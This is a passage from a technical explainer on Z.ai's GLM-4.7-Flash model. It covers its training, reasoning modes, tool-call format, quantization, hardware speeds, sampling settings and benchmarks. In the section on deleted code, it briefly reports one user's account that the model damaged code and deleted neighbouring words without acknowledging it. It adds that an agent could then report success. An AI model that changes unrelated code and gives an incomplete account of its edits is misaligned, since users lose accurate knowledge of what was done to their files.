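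*AsyncTLS* left out four other RULER tasks because the model's results on them were abnormal under the test software's default settings. In these tasks, the model has to find a single fact, sometimes among decoys. A model that finds several facts at once almost perfectly should be able to find one, so the abnormal results are more likely due to the test setup than to the model's memory.

In its main experiment, *AsyncTLS* limited the model to 512 selected tokens from the cache at each step. The average fell only to 81.5 with the paper's own method, but to 53.3 with Quest, an older method that selects whole blocks of tokens. So for this kind of task, the model needs only a small part of its cache at each step, provided the engine selects the right part. Z.ai used a related idea in GLM-5, the flagship that followed in February. According to The Kaitchup, GLM-5 combines MLA with DeepSeek Sparse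 Attention, which also speeds up work with long texts.

GLM-4.7-Flash does much worse when it has to reason about a long text. It scored 35% on Artificial Analysis's long-context reasoning test, according to LLMBase, which republishes the testing company's results. The large GLM-4.7 scored 64% on the same test, according to Design for Online's *Z.ai: GLM 4.7*. Both models accept about 200,000 tokens, so the gap comes from how they use the text.

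Even the larger GLM-4.7 has trouble with long agent tasks. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested models on agent tasks with increasing amounts of context, and GLM-4.7's score fell from 76.0 with the least context to 5.3 with the most. Part of the drop could come from exceeding its context window, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which has a window of more than a million tokens, also fell from 64.0 to 17.3. *LOCA-bench* did not test GLM-4.7-Flash. Given its lower reasoning score, it probably handles long contexts no better than GLM-4.7, so people using it as an agent have good reason to start a new conversation for each task instead of letting one fill the window.

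## Training, reasoning modes and tool use

Z.ai has published very little about how it made GLM-4.7-Flash. The model card gives benchmark scores, test settings and launch commands. For everything else, it links to the GLM-4.5 technical report from August 2025 and the announcement of the larger GLM-4.7 from December 2025.

### What Z.ai has and hasn't disclosed

The card and Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-4.7*, contain no information on the model's training data, the number of training tokens, the computation used, or whether Z.ai distilled the model from GLM-4.7 by training it to reproduce the larger model's outputs. Z.ai can't simply have cut the larger model down. GLM-4.5, which has the same parameter counts as GLM-4.7, uses grouped-query attention with 96 heads, while GLM-4.7-Flash uses MLA with 20. So Z.ai probably trained the small model separately from the start, but it could still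 have used text from GLM-4.7 in the later stages.

Z.ai seems to have released only the finished model. People who train models further often prefer base weights, which are saved before the developer trains the model to follow instructions. The second discussion thread on the model's Hugging Face page, titled "Base model", drew eight approving reactions, but the model card offers no base weights. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-4.7-Flash-NVFP4*, one of Unsloth's compressed copies, uses the label "Base model" only for the model that Unsloth started from.

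The model card and documentation page don't report any safety testing. The nearest published results are in Z.ai's report *GLM-4.5* (2025), for which the company ran SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. GLM-4.5 scored 89.9% and its smaller sibling, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 87.8%. Both did worst on unfairness and bias, with 77.4% and 74.7%. These scores are weak evidence about GLM-4.7-Flash, which is a different and much smaller model. A multiple-choice test also can't measure whether an agent with access to someone's files will avoid damaging them.

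Z.ai's report on its next flagship, *GLM-5* (2026), has some clues. GLM-4.7-Flash resembles GLM-5 more than GLM-4.5 in several ways:

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-5 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Released | July 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
| Training tokens | 23 trillion | not published | 28.5 trillion |
| Attention | grouped-query | MLA | MLA with sparse attention |
| Numbers per key | 128 | 256 | 256 |
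| Longest training text, in tokens | 131,072 | not published (accepts 202,752) | 202,752 |

In Z.ai's training experiments with Muon, the algorithm that updates the parameters after each batch, a model with MLA scored 33.5 on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 38.5 for one with grouped-query attention. The MLA model stored 576 numbers per token and layer, as GLM-4.7-Flash does. Z.ai recovered most of the loss, reaching 36.7, by applying Muon to each attention head's matrices separately. It has not disclosed whether it did this for GLM-4.7-Flash.

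Z.ai also used GLM-4.7-Flash to test sparse attention, in which the model reads only selected earlier tokens. It spent 1,000 steps training only the part that selects the tokens, then trained the whole model on 150 billion tokens. On RULER, the fact-finding test, the sparse version scored 0.35 points below the original with texts of 128,000 tokens and slightly above it with texts of 16,000 to 64,000. The original's score fell from 93.0 at 32,000 tokens to 79.2 at 128,000.

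### The recipe for GLM-4.5

Z.ai documented the following recipe for GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air, not for GLM-4.7-Flash. It probably used the same main stages for the small model, since it also used them for GLM-5, but the amounts and details may differ.

Z.ai pre-trained the model to predict the next token of text, mostly from English and Chinese web pages. It sorted the pages by quality, threw out the worst and repeated the best more than three times. It sorted code the same way. The model also learned to fill in missing code from the text before and after it, which editors use for code completion. The model card doesn't cover whether GLM-4.7-Flash supports this. Later in pre-training, Z.ai raised the share of code, mathematics and science.

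According to the GLM-4.5 report, the step *u* for updating the router biases was 0.001 for the first 15 trillion tokens and zero after that, so the biases stopped changing well before training ended. Besides the biases, Z.ai used a very weak penalty on uneven loads within a single text.

Mid-training then used smaller, more specialized datasets. Z.ai joined files from the same software project into one long text so the model could learn how they depend on each other. It also added bug reports with the code changes that fixed them. Next came worked solutions written by a reasoning model and, in the last stage, long documents and synthetic records of agents at work. The maximum length of a training text increased from 4,096 tokens in pre-training to 32,768 and then 131,072.

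After that, Z.ai trained three specialized models, one each for reasoning, agent work and general chat. Its report calls them experts, but each is a whole model, unlike the experts inside a layer. Z.ai first trained each one to imitate a small set of good examples, then used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training favors the attempts that score well. Finally, Z.ai trained a single model to imitate millions of the specialists' answers.

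RL works best on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a bug with tests. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the average:

advantage of attempt *i* = score of attempt *i* − average score of all attempts

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times, and two attempts pass the tests. With a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each score gives the two successful attempts an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures −0.25, so training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Z.ai therefore switched to harder problems as training went on. In the second stage, it used problems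 that the model failed in all eight attempts but solved at least once in 512.

Z.ai drew the training tasks for coding agents from real bug reports and code changes on GitHub, and scored each attempt mainly on whether the project's tests passed. This didn't directly reward tidy code or small changes. If the model produced a malformed tool call, the attempt stopped immediately and scored zero.

A last round of RL dealt with faults such as endless repetition, mixed languages and broken formatting. These often affected less than 1% of outputs, too few for ordinary training to correct the faults efficiently, so Z.ai collected prompts that were especially likely to cause them.

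### The tool-call format

Most systems write tool calls, the model's requests to the harness, in JSON, a common format for structured data that encloses text in quotation marks. Any quotation mark inside the text then needs a backslash in front of it, and so does any backslash. This is called escaping, and program code needs a lot of it. For example, this line of Python prints a word and a line break:

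```
print("Total\n")
```

Inside JSON, it becomes:

```
"print(\"Total\\n\")"
```

A model that edits code through JSON has to get every one of these backslashes right. For GLM-4.5, Z.ai designed a format that mostly avoids them. A pair of markers encloses the whole call, which begins with the function's name. Within the call, each argument's name and value have their own pairs of markers, and code between them can stay as it is. Z.ai reported that this reduced escaping without making tool calls less accurate.

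A parser in the inference engine finds these markers and turns the call into structured data for the harness. The launch commands in GLM-4.7-Flash's card select the "glm47" parser for tool calls and the "glm45" parser for reasoning. This suggests that Z.ai changed some detail of the tool-call format after GLM-4.5 but kept the reasoning format the same.

### Fixing a small bug, step by step

Suppose a user complains that a website's last page is missing when there are 10 items and each page shows 3. The fault is in a file called pager.py:

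```
def page_count(items, size):
    return items // size
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down, so 10 items give 3 pages instead of 4. An agent might fix this in six requests:

1. The harness sends its instructions, the complaint and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running tests. The model writes some reasoning about where the fault could be, then a call to read pager.py.
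2. The harness adds the file's contents. The model's reasoning identifies the rounding as the cause, and it calls the editing tool to change the line to `items // size + 1`.
3. The harness confirms the edit. The model calls the tool that runs the tests.
4. The harness adds the test output. The test with 10 items passes, but one with 9 items fails because the function returns 4 pages instead of 3. The model's reasoning traces this to the added 1, which is wrong when the items fill the last page exactly. It changes the line to `(items + size - 1) // size`.
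5. The harness confirms the second edit, and the model runs the tests again.
6. All tests pass. The model writes a short summary without a tool call, and the harness stops.

The table gives plausible token counts for this job.

| Request | New text from the harness | Reasoning | Call or answer | Total input |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 150 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 3,800 |
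| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 4,250 |
| 4 | 400 | 250 | 100 | 4,750 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5,150 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 5,450 |
| Total | 4,300 | 900 | 500 | 26,400 |

### What the reasoning modes cost

Z.ai describes three reasoning modes. With Interleaved Thinking, the model reasons before every answer and tool call. Preserved Thinking keeps the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Turn-level Thinking lets the user switch reasoning on or off for each request. According to Z.ai's documentation page *Thinking Mode*, reasoning is on by default throughout the GLM-4.7 series. Z.ai doesn't publish typical token counts for any of the modes.

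In the example, Interleaved Thinking accounts for 900 of the 1,400 tokens that the model writes. The harness also sends the reasoning back with later requests, which adds 2,650 tokens to the input. Reasoning nearly triples the output but adds about 11% to the input. It may well save at least as many tokens as it adds, because a model that skipped the reasoning in request 4 might need several more edits to find the right formula.

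Preserved Thinking keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the text when the user asks for something else after a job is done. Otherwise that reasoning is removed, and the model may have to work out the same things again. Keeping it takes up space. If a quarter of the text in the earlier 50-step job was reasoning, it would take up 25,000 tokens, which is an eighth of the context window and about 1.4 gigabytes of KV cache.

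Keeping the reasoning can still be cheaper at first. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so deleting the first piece of reasoning makes nearly all of the cache after it useless. The server then has to process the remaining 75,000 tokens again at full price. On FlashX, the first follow-up request would cost about 0.5 cents in repeated input if Z.ai's server deleted the reasoning, and 0.1 cents if it kept the reasoning and had all 100,000 tokens in its cache. Each later request would cost slightly less with the shorter text. At these prices, keeping the reasoning is cheaper overall if the follow-up takes fewer than 18 requests. On a home computer, keeping it saves time because the machine doesn't have to process the long text again.

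For the GLM-4.7 series, Preserved Thinking is on by default in Z.ai's subscription for coding tools and off in its standard API. LM Studio keeps earlier reasoning by default. Z.ai recommends the mode mainly for coding and other agent work. In the model card, it also asks testers to turn the mode on for multi-turn benchmarks.

Preserved Thinking only works if the harness sends the reasoning back complete, unedited and in the original order, and many harnesses don't. Willison (2025) quoted a passage about M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, that attributed the problem to OpenAI's widely used Chat Completion API, which has no way to pass reasoning back. The engine can also lose the reasoning. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*, the large GLM-4.7 sometimes leaves out the marker that opens its reasoning, and vLLM's parser then reports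 that there was none. GLM-4.7-Flash uses the same parser, so it may have the same problem. In either case, the user sees no error, but the agent repeatedly works out things it had already worked out.

Turning reasoning off for a request saves reasoning tokens and shortens the wait. Z.ai suggests it for simple requests, such as looking up a fact or changing a few words. The model card for the large GLM-4.7 lists a setting, `enable_thinking`, that does this when the model runs locally in vLLM or SGLang. LM Studio has a similar switch for GLM-4.7-Flash. One Hugging Face user asked why users have to decide this rather than the model. The older GLM-4.6 used what Z.ai calls hybrid thinking by default. In the newer GLM-5.3, users can't turn reasoning off.

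### Malformed calls, loops and deleted code

A malformed tool call can end a job early. If the model leaves out a marker, the parser may not recognize the call and may pass it on as ordinary text. A harness that treats any text without a call as the final answer then stops before the task is finished. *Tool call printed in chat with GLM 5.2, can't continue, dead response*, a July 2026 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes something like this. The call appeared in the chat as text, and the session ended. This is one user's report about a later and larger model, and the fault could have been Cursor's.

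Z.ai measured how often tool calls succeeded for GLM-4.5, but not for GLM-4.7-Flash. In 52 programming tasks in Claude Code, 90.6% of GLM-4.5's calls succeeded, compared with 89.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a job with 50 calls would have about five failures. Most failures add only a step or two, because the harness returns an error message and the model can try again.

The model can get stuck in two kinds of loop. In the first, it repeats the same words until it reaches the output limit, which several users reported in the first weeks. The scoring fault in llama.cpp explains some of those cases, and the repeat penalty may explain others. In the second, an agent repeats the same actions, for example by making an edit, seeing a test fail, undoing the edit and making it again. A harness can't easily detect this kind of loop because each step looks reasonable, so the simplest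 protection is to limit the number of steps. Z.ai set a limit of 100 when it tested GLM-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

The most worrying report for anyone who lets the model edit files came from the Hugging Face user g0t4 in August 2026. When editing Lua programs, the model repeatedly damaged line-break codes (`\n`) inside strings, even after being told to leave unrelated code alone. It often deleted neighboring words too, without acknowledging it. Nobody else in the thread had confirmed the problem. The user was running an 8-bit compressed copy in llama.cpp, so the cause could be the model, the compression or the software.

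The symptom fits an escaping problem. Z.ai's format lets the model write code without extra backslashes, but engines and harnesses usually exchange tool calls as JSON, which adds the backslashes back. If one program adds or removes one too many, the model sees `\\n` where the file has `\n` and may try to correct it. This is only a guess, but a user could test it by comparing the file with the text the harness sends to the model.

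Tests don't always catch such damage. If the edit to pager.py had also corrupted a line break in an error message further down, the page-count tests would still have passed, and the agent would have reported success. A user can catch this by keeping the project under version control and reading every changed line before accepting the work.

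## Running the model on one's own machine

GLM-4.7-Flash has 31.2 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the original weights take up about 62 gigabytes. Almost no home computer has a graphics card with that much memory, so most people who run the model at home use a quantized copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. At exactly 4 bits, the weights would take up 15.6 gigabytes. Real 4-bit copies take up 16 to 18 gigabytes because they keep some parameters at higher precision and store extra numbers for decoding the rest.

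Unsloth says its 4-bit copy of the model is about 18 gigabytes and recommends a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its guide also lists 32 gigabytes for "full precision", but an 8-bit copy takes about that much, and the original is twice that size.

### Fitting the model on a 24-gigabyte card

The memory also has to hold the KV cache, which takes 54,144 bytes per token, and the engine's working data, for which one gigabyte is a reasonable guess. With a context of 65,536 tokens, the sum is:

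- weights at about 4 bits: 18.0 GB
- KV cache: 65,536 × 54,144 bytes = 3.5 GB
- working data: about 1 GB
- total: about 22.5 GB

This fits on a 24-gigabyte card, with a little left over for the screen. The full context window doesn't fit, because its cache alone takes 11 gigabytes. A smaller copy of the weights leaves room for a longer context:

| Weights | Longest context on a 24 GB card |
| :--- | :--- |
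| 18.0 GB | about 92,000 tokens |
| 16.6 GB | about 118,000 tokens |
| 13.3 GB | about 180,000 tokens |
| 10.2 GB | the full 202,752 tokens |

Some early reports make the model appear to need much more memory than this. On January 20, 2026, the blog post *vLLM Tuning For Low Memory* described a machine with two 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 graphics cards. With the original weights, vLLM had room for only 8,000 tokens, and with a 4-bit copy, it had room for 82,000. A cache of full keys and values would give roughly these limits, so the blogger had probably run into the vLLM fault that prevented cache compression.

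OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is easier to fit in memory. OpenAI published it with its expert weights already in MXFP4, a format that averages 4.25 bits per parameter because each group of 32 4-bit numbers shares one 8-bit scale. The download is about 14 gigabytes, less than a quarter the size of Z.ai's. A 4-bit copy of GLM-4.7-Flash is only three or four gigabytes larger than gpt-oss-20b, but it may perform somewhat worse than the version Z.ai released. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with the compression in place, so its published scores already include any loss from it.

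### How quantization works

A quantization program divides the weights into small blocks, often of 32 numbers, and does the following for each block:

1. Find a scale, for example by dividing the largest weight by the largest whole number that the format can store.
2. Divide every weight by the scale and round the result to a whole number.
3. Store the whole numbers and the scale.

To use the weights, the engine multiplies the whole numbers by the scale. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, while two bits can represent only four, such as −2 to 1. If a block contains the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, the scale is 0.10 with four bits and 0.70 with two bits.

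| Original weight | 4-bit number | Restored | 2-bit number | Restored |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 4 bits, the restored weights are close to the originals, but with 2 bits, three of the four become zero. The scale also takes up space. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" format uses 4.5 bits per weight.

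In practice, many programs choose the scales by first running the model on sample text to find which weights get multiplied by large inputs, since errors in those weights change the output most. They then pick scales that keep those errors small, even if other weights become less accurate.

The design of GLM-4.7-Flash suits this kind of compression. The routed experts hold 89% of its parameters, but each processes only about one token in 16. A rounding error in a routed expert affects only those tokens, while an error in the attention parts or a shared expert affects every token. Myric's copies keep 6.4 to 6.9 bits per parameter in the parts that process every token, which takes only about 1.8 gigabytes, and apply nearly all of the compression to the routed experts. Myric also gave the first and last layers more bits than the middle ones.

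The dimensions of the experts also make the model easier to compress. The most compact formats in llama.cpp work on blocks of 256 numbers, and each expert is 1,536 wide, which is a multiple of 256. By contrast, Unsloth points out that some dimensions of gpt-oss aren't divisible by 128, so parts of that model can't be compressed below a certain number of bits.

### What compression costs in quality

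Myric measured the effect with two tests. One was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in 12 has a perplexity of 12. Lower perplexity is better. Myric used WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles.

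The other test was agentic coding, in which the model worked on five programming tasks in OpenCode, an open-source agent harness. Myric then ran the tasks' 59 test cases separately instead of relying on the agent's own report of success.

| File size | Bits per parameter | Bits in the routed experts | Perplexity | Test cases passed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 62.5 GB (original) | 16 | 16 | 12.11 | 55 of 59 |
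| 16.6 GB | 4.25 | 4.03 | 12.75 | 53 of 59 |
| 13.3 GB | 3.40 | 3.05 | 13.84 | 53 of 59 |
| 10.2 GB | 2.62 | 2.24 | 15.80 | 38 of 59 |

Myric ran the coding test only once for each size. Tokens are chosen partly at random, so a second run could give different scores, and the gap between 55 and 53 means very little. Both lost test cases belong to one task, writing a memory allocator, which even the original didn't finish.

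The 59 test cases also provide less evidence than 59 independent ones would, because test cases for the same program tend to fail together when one mistake breaks many of them. The smallest copy lost 13 test cases on a single task, a parser for mathematical expressions, where it passed 7 of 20 and the other three versions passed all 20. One bad run could explain that difference, but the smallest copy's perplexity was also 30% worse than the original's, so it probably is weaker.

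The perplexity figures may overstate how much compression harms the model's coding. The sample text that guided the compression was mostly code, while the perplexity test used encyclopedia articles. The 13.3-gigabyte copy had a perplexity 14% above the original's but did as well on the coding tasks as the 16.6-gigabyte copy. Unsloth recommends at least 4 bits, and five tasks are too few to show that fewer would be enough. Someone with a 24-gigabyte card has little reason to use fewer than 4 bits unless the work needs more than about 100,000 tokens of context.

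### Machines with a small graphics card

An engine can keep some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card. Ordinary memory is cheaper and usually larger, but slower. Unsloth advises that the two kinds of memory together should exceed the size of the model file. Otherwise the engine has to read weights from disk while it runs. In the discussion thread *Possible to run this in 8GB VRAM + 48GB RAM?*, one user reported running a quantized copy "comfortably" in LM Studio on a computer with an old 8-gigabyte Radeon card and 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory, but gave no speed.

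The best way to divide the model is to keep the routed experts in system memory and everything else on the graphics card. At 6 or 7 bits per parameter, the parts on the card need only about two gigabytes, plus the KV cache. The CPU runs the chosen experts, and the graphics card does the rest of the computation.

*GLM-4.7-Flash IQ5_K Benchmark* measured the demands of running a 5-bit copy of the model on a server with an RTX PRO 6000 card and a 16-core AMD EPYC processor. It began with a prompt of 31,151 tokens.

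| Where the weights were | Time to read the prompt | Output, tokens per second |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| All on the graphics card | 8 seconds | 99 |
| Routed experts in ordinary memory | 19 seconds | 67 |
| All in ordinary memory, no graphics card | 310 seconds | 20 |

Keeping the experts off the card reduced output speed by a third, which is worthwhile for someone who couldn't otherwise run the model. The benchmark page suggests that a 24-gigabyte card should also reach 60 tokens per second in this arrangement, which is optimistic for a home computer. The test server had twelve memory channels and an ordinary desktop has two, so the desktop can read the experts only about a sixth as fast.

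Running the model without a graphics card is less practical for an agent. Twenty tokens per second is faster than most people read, but when the harness sends a long file, a five-minute wait for the first word is hard to accept.

### Speeds on named hardware

Published speeds for the model vary widely with the card, the engine, the size of the copy and the length of the text. The bookmark collector klotz summarized a Reddit post about an RTX 5090. In the forum thread *Make GLM-4.7-Flash go BRRRRR*, a user measured the model's speed on a small ASUS desktop with NVIDIA's GB10 chip. The table lists these results with the one from the RTX PRO 6000. The file sizes are estimates based on the number of bits.

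| Hardware | Engine | Weights | Date | Output, tokens per second |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | llama.cpp | 6-bit, about 25 GB | not given | 150 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | ik_llama.cpp, a variant of llama.cpp | 5-bit, about 21 GB | early 2026 | 99 |
| ASUS GB10 desktop | vLLM, modified | 4-bit, about 18 GB | early 2026 | 41 |

When the ASUS user tested longer texts, output fell to 21 tokens per second after 100,000 tokens and to 13.6 after 195,000. Most of the slowdown comes from the KV cache, which the engine reads in full for every new token. At 100,000 tokens the cache takes up 5.4 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the active weights at 4 bits. Each additional 100,000 tokens added about 25 milliseconds per output token. Reading the text before generating output took a minute and a half for 100,000 tokens and five and a half minutes for 195,000.

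Those speeds required another change to vLLM besides adding the missing name. When vLLM computed attention for this model, it always divided the earlier text into four pieces, regardless of length. A graphics processor has many units that can work at once, so four pieces left most of them idle. The user raised the number to 64 for the published measurements and later wrote a formula that chooses between 32 and 128 based on the text's length.

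Shrinking the file speeds up output by less than the reduction in size. On a machine that Myric doesn't name, the 16.6-gigabyte copy produced 64.2 tokens per second, the 13.3-gigabyte copy 71.4 and the 10.2-gigabyte copy 78.7. The smallest copy is 38% smaller than the largest but produces tokens only 23% faster, because Myric kept more than 6 bits for the parameters outside the routed experts, which make up about half of those used for each token. By the parameter counts given earlier, the engine reads about 2.5 gigabytes per token with the largest copy and 2.0 with the smallest. Multiplying each speed by the data read per token gives between 155 and 160 gigabytes per second for all three copies, so memory speed was probably the limit.

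### "20 times slower" than gpt-oss-20b

In the first days after release, the model was very slow in llama.cpp. One of the earliest discussion threads on Z.ai's Hugging Face page is titled "llama.cpp inference - 20 times (!) slower than OSS 20 on a RTX 5090". The user who opened it got 40 tokens per second from a 4-bit copy with an empty context and fewer than 10 after 15,000 tokens, compared with 200 to 400 from gpt-oss-20b on the same card. The model was therefore five to ten times slower with an empty context, and roughly 20 times slower with a long one.

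The cause was flash attention, a normally faster way of computing attention. Without it, an engine writes a table of scores for all the earlier tokens to the card's main memory and then reads it back. Flash attention gets the same result by working through the text in small blocks that stay in the card's fastest memory. But llama.cpp's code for NVIDIA cards didn't yet support flash attention with this model's dimensions, so when a user turned it on, the engine moved the attention calculation to the computer's main processor, which is far slower at it.

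Turning flash attention off raised the user's speed to 140 tokens per second, but it still fell to about 50 after 15,000 tokens. Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2026) described the same symptoms on several machines, along with unusually high CPU use, and reported that later changes to llama.cpp restored normal speeds. On January 22, Unsloth announced that llama.cpp had adopted the fix for NVIDIA cards.

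Users still reported problems with flash attention on some older and non-NVIDIA hardware. The newsletter also covered a complaint that it halved the model's speed on the Tesla P40, a 2016 card that hobbyists buy secondhand. In February, Weekly Project News reported crashes on AMD cards when users combined flash attention with a quantized KV cache. The crashes occurred with version 7.1.1 of ROCm, AMD's GPU computing software, and going back to version 7.0.1 fixed them.

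Even with flash attention, GLM-4.7-Flash may slow down faster than its competitors as the text grows. A user in the thread *Inference Much slower as compared to other A3B Models* ran four models in llama.cpp on one slow machine, probably without an NVIDIA card. The table shows their output speeds with flash attention on.

| Model | Weights | Empty context | After 8,096 tokens | Change |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
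| gpt-oss-20b | about 4-bit | 16.6 | 14.9 | −10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8-bit | 13.4 | 8.9 | −33% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 8-bit | 12.1 | 11.5 | −5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 8-bit | 11.0 | 5.6 | −49% |

With an empty context, gpt-oss-20b is faster partly because its weights are smaller, but that doesn't explain why GLM-4.7-Flash slows down as the context grows. At 8,096 tokens, the KV cache of GLM-4.7-Flash takes only 0.44 gigabytes, about a ninth of the size of its active weights at 8 bits, so reading the cache can't have halved the speed. The extra arithmetic that MLA needs probably explains part of the drop on a slow processor, and new, unoptimized code in llama.cpp may explain the rest. These figures date from the first weeks after release, so they are a poor guide to current versions.

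### Drafting tokens ahead

A model normally has to finish one token before it can start the next. Multi-token prediction (MTP) gets around this with the model's draft layer, which makes cheap guesses about upcoming tokens. With two guesses at a time, one round goes as follows:

1. The main model produces a token.
2. The draft layer takes that token and the main model's last vector and guesses the next token, then uses its own guess to make a second one.
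3. The main model processes the new token and both guesses together, which shows what it would have chosen at each position.
4. The engine keeps the guesses up to the first one that differs from the main model's choice, and puts the main model's token there instead. If both guesses were right, the main model's next token comes as an addition.

The main model determines every token in the output, so drafting shouldn't change the quality. Drafting saves time because the engine reads the shared parts of the model from memory once for all three tokens.

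With the 10.2-gigabyte copy, Myric measured 78.7 tokens per second without drafting and 116.2 with it, an increase of 48%. In the coding tasks, the main model accepted 64.5% of this copy's guesses, or 1.29 of the two in each round, so a round produced about 2.3 tokens on average. If the acceptance rate was similar in the speed test, each round took about 1.55 times as long as generating one token without drafting. Rounds take longer because the draft layer takes time to run and because the engine has to read more experts, since the three tokens mostly use different ones.

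Compressing the model doesn't seem to lower the acceptance rate of the draft layer's guesses, which was 58.5% for the original and between 59% and 65% for the three compressed copies. Myric stored the draft layer with about 4 bits per parameter, so it adds only around 0.7 gigabytes to the file.

Users of vLLM and SGLang could draft tokens from the start, because the launch commands in Z.ai's model card, which Unsloth reproduces, turn the feature on. The card's vLLM command drafts one token at a time. llama.cpp users waited more than six months for support. The programmer jacekpoplawski (2026) proposed the necessary code in June, in *GLM-4.7-Flash MTP support*, and the project adopted it in early August. Older versions of llama.cpp cannot load Myric's files and give an error about the wrong number of tensors. The error means that llama.cpp needs an update, though it looks like the result of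 a damaged download.

### Sampling settings

The engine uses the model's scores to pick each token partly at random, and the user can control how. Unsloth published these settings after consulting Z.ai:

| Use | Temperature | Top-p | Min-p in llama.cpp | Repeat penalty |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| General | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | off, or 1.0 |
| Tool calls and coding agents | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.01 | off, or 1.0 |

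The engine divides the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 1.0, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.7, they get 77%, 18% and 4%, so the engine picks the most likely token more often. The lower temperature suits tool calls, where one unlikely token can ruin the format.

The other two settings remove unlikely tokens before the engine picks one. With a top-p of 0.95, the engine considers only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability, while a top-p of 1.0 removes nothing. With a min-p of 0.01, it drops any token less than a hundredth as likely as the most likely one. Unsloth lists this setting because llama.cpp defaults to 0.05, which removes more tokens.

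The repeat penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have appeared recently, which is meant to stop a model from looping. Unsloth warns users to turn it off for GLM-4.7-Flash because it badly damages the model's output. Program code has to repeat itself exactly. Suppose the next token should be the variable name `items`, with a score of 10, and the runner-up is `item`, with 9.5. A penalty of 1.1 divides the score of `items` down to 9.1, so the wrong name becomes the likelier choice. The same thing can happen to brackets, indentation and the markers around a tool call.

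Some programs turn the repeat penalty on by default, and some users add it themselves. One user in the NVIDIA forum thread posted a configuration for Ollama, a popular program for running local models, with the penalty set to 1.05 and the temperature to 0.2. Unsloth advises against running its files in Ollama because the program may not format conversations the way the model expects.

Even with the right settings, the model can get stuck in a loop. In the forum thread *Super simple llama.cpp Vulkan GLM-4.7 Flash setup*, a user of OpenCode reported that it kept writing slashes endlessly. This happened with the original 16-bit weights and, somewhat less often, with an 8-bit copy, so heavy compression can't have been the cause.

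## Z.ai's benchmark table and the comparison with gpt-oss-20b

Z.ai supports its claim to have "the strongest model in the 30B class" with one table in the model card, comparing three models on seven benchmarks. Unsloth reproduces the table. All scores are percentages, and the last column, added here, shows the gap between GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-20b.

| Benchmark | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | gpt-oss-20b | Lead over gpt-oss-20b |
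| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| AIME 25 | 91.6 | 85.0 | 91.7 | −0.1 |
| GPQA | 75.2 | 73.4 | 71.5 | +3.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | +3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.4 | 9.8 | 10.9 | +3.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | +25.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 79.5 | 49.0 | 47.7 | +31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 42.8 | 2.29 | 28.3 | +14.5 |

GLM-4.7-Flash scores higher than gpt-oss-20b on six benchmarks and 0.1 points lower on AIME. It also scores higher than Alibaba's model on six benchmarks and 2 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

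The first four benchmarks ask questions that a model can answer in one go:

- AIME 25 is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard even for people with a doctorate in another field and access to the web.
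- LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and runs the model's program on hidden test cases.
- Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that specialists wrote in many academic fields.

The other three require an agent that uses tools over many steps:

- SWE-bench Verified asks for code changes that fix real software issues. OpenAI had people check its 500 tasks because the original SWE-bench contained vague descriptions and graded some correct fixes as wrong, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).
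- τ²-Bench has the model handle customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company. Another language model plays the customer.
- BrowseComp asks for facts that are easy to check but hard to find on the web. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* puts it at 1,266 questions, and according to *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*, people couldn't solve them in under ten minutes.

GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-20b score within 3.7 points of each other on each of the four question-and-answer tests. GLM-4.7-Flash's large leads are all on the agent tests, where scores depend most on the tester's setup.

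### Which gaps are too small to matter

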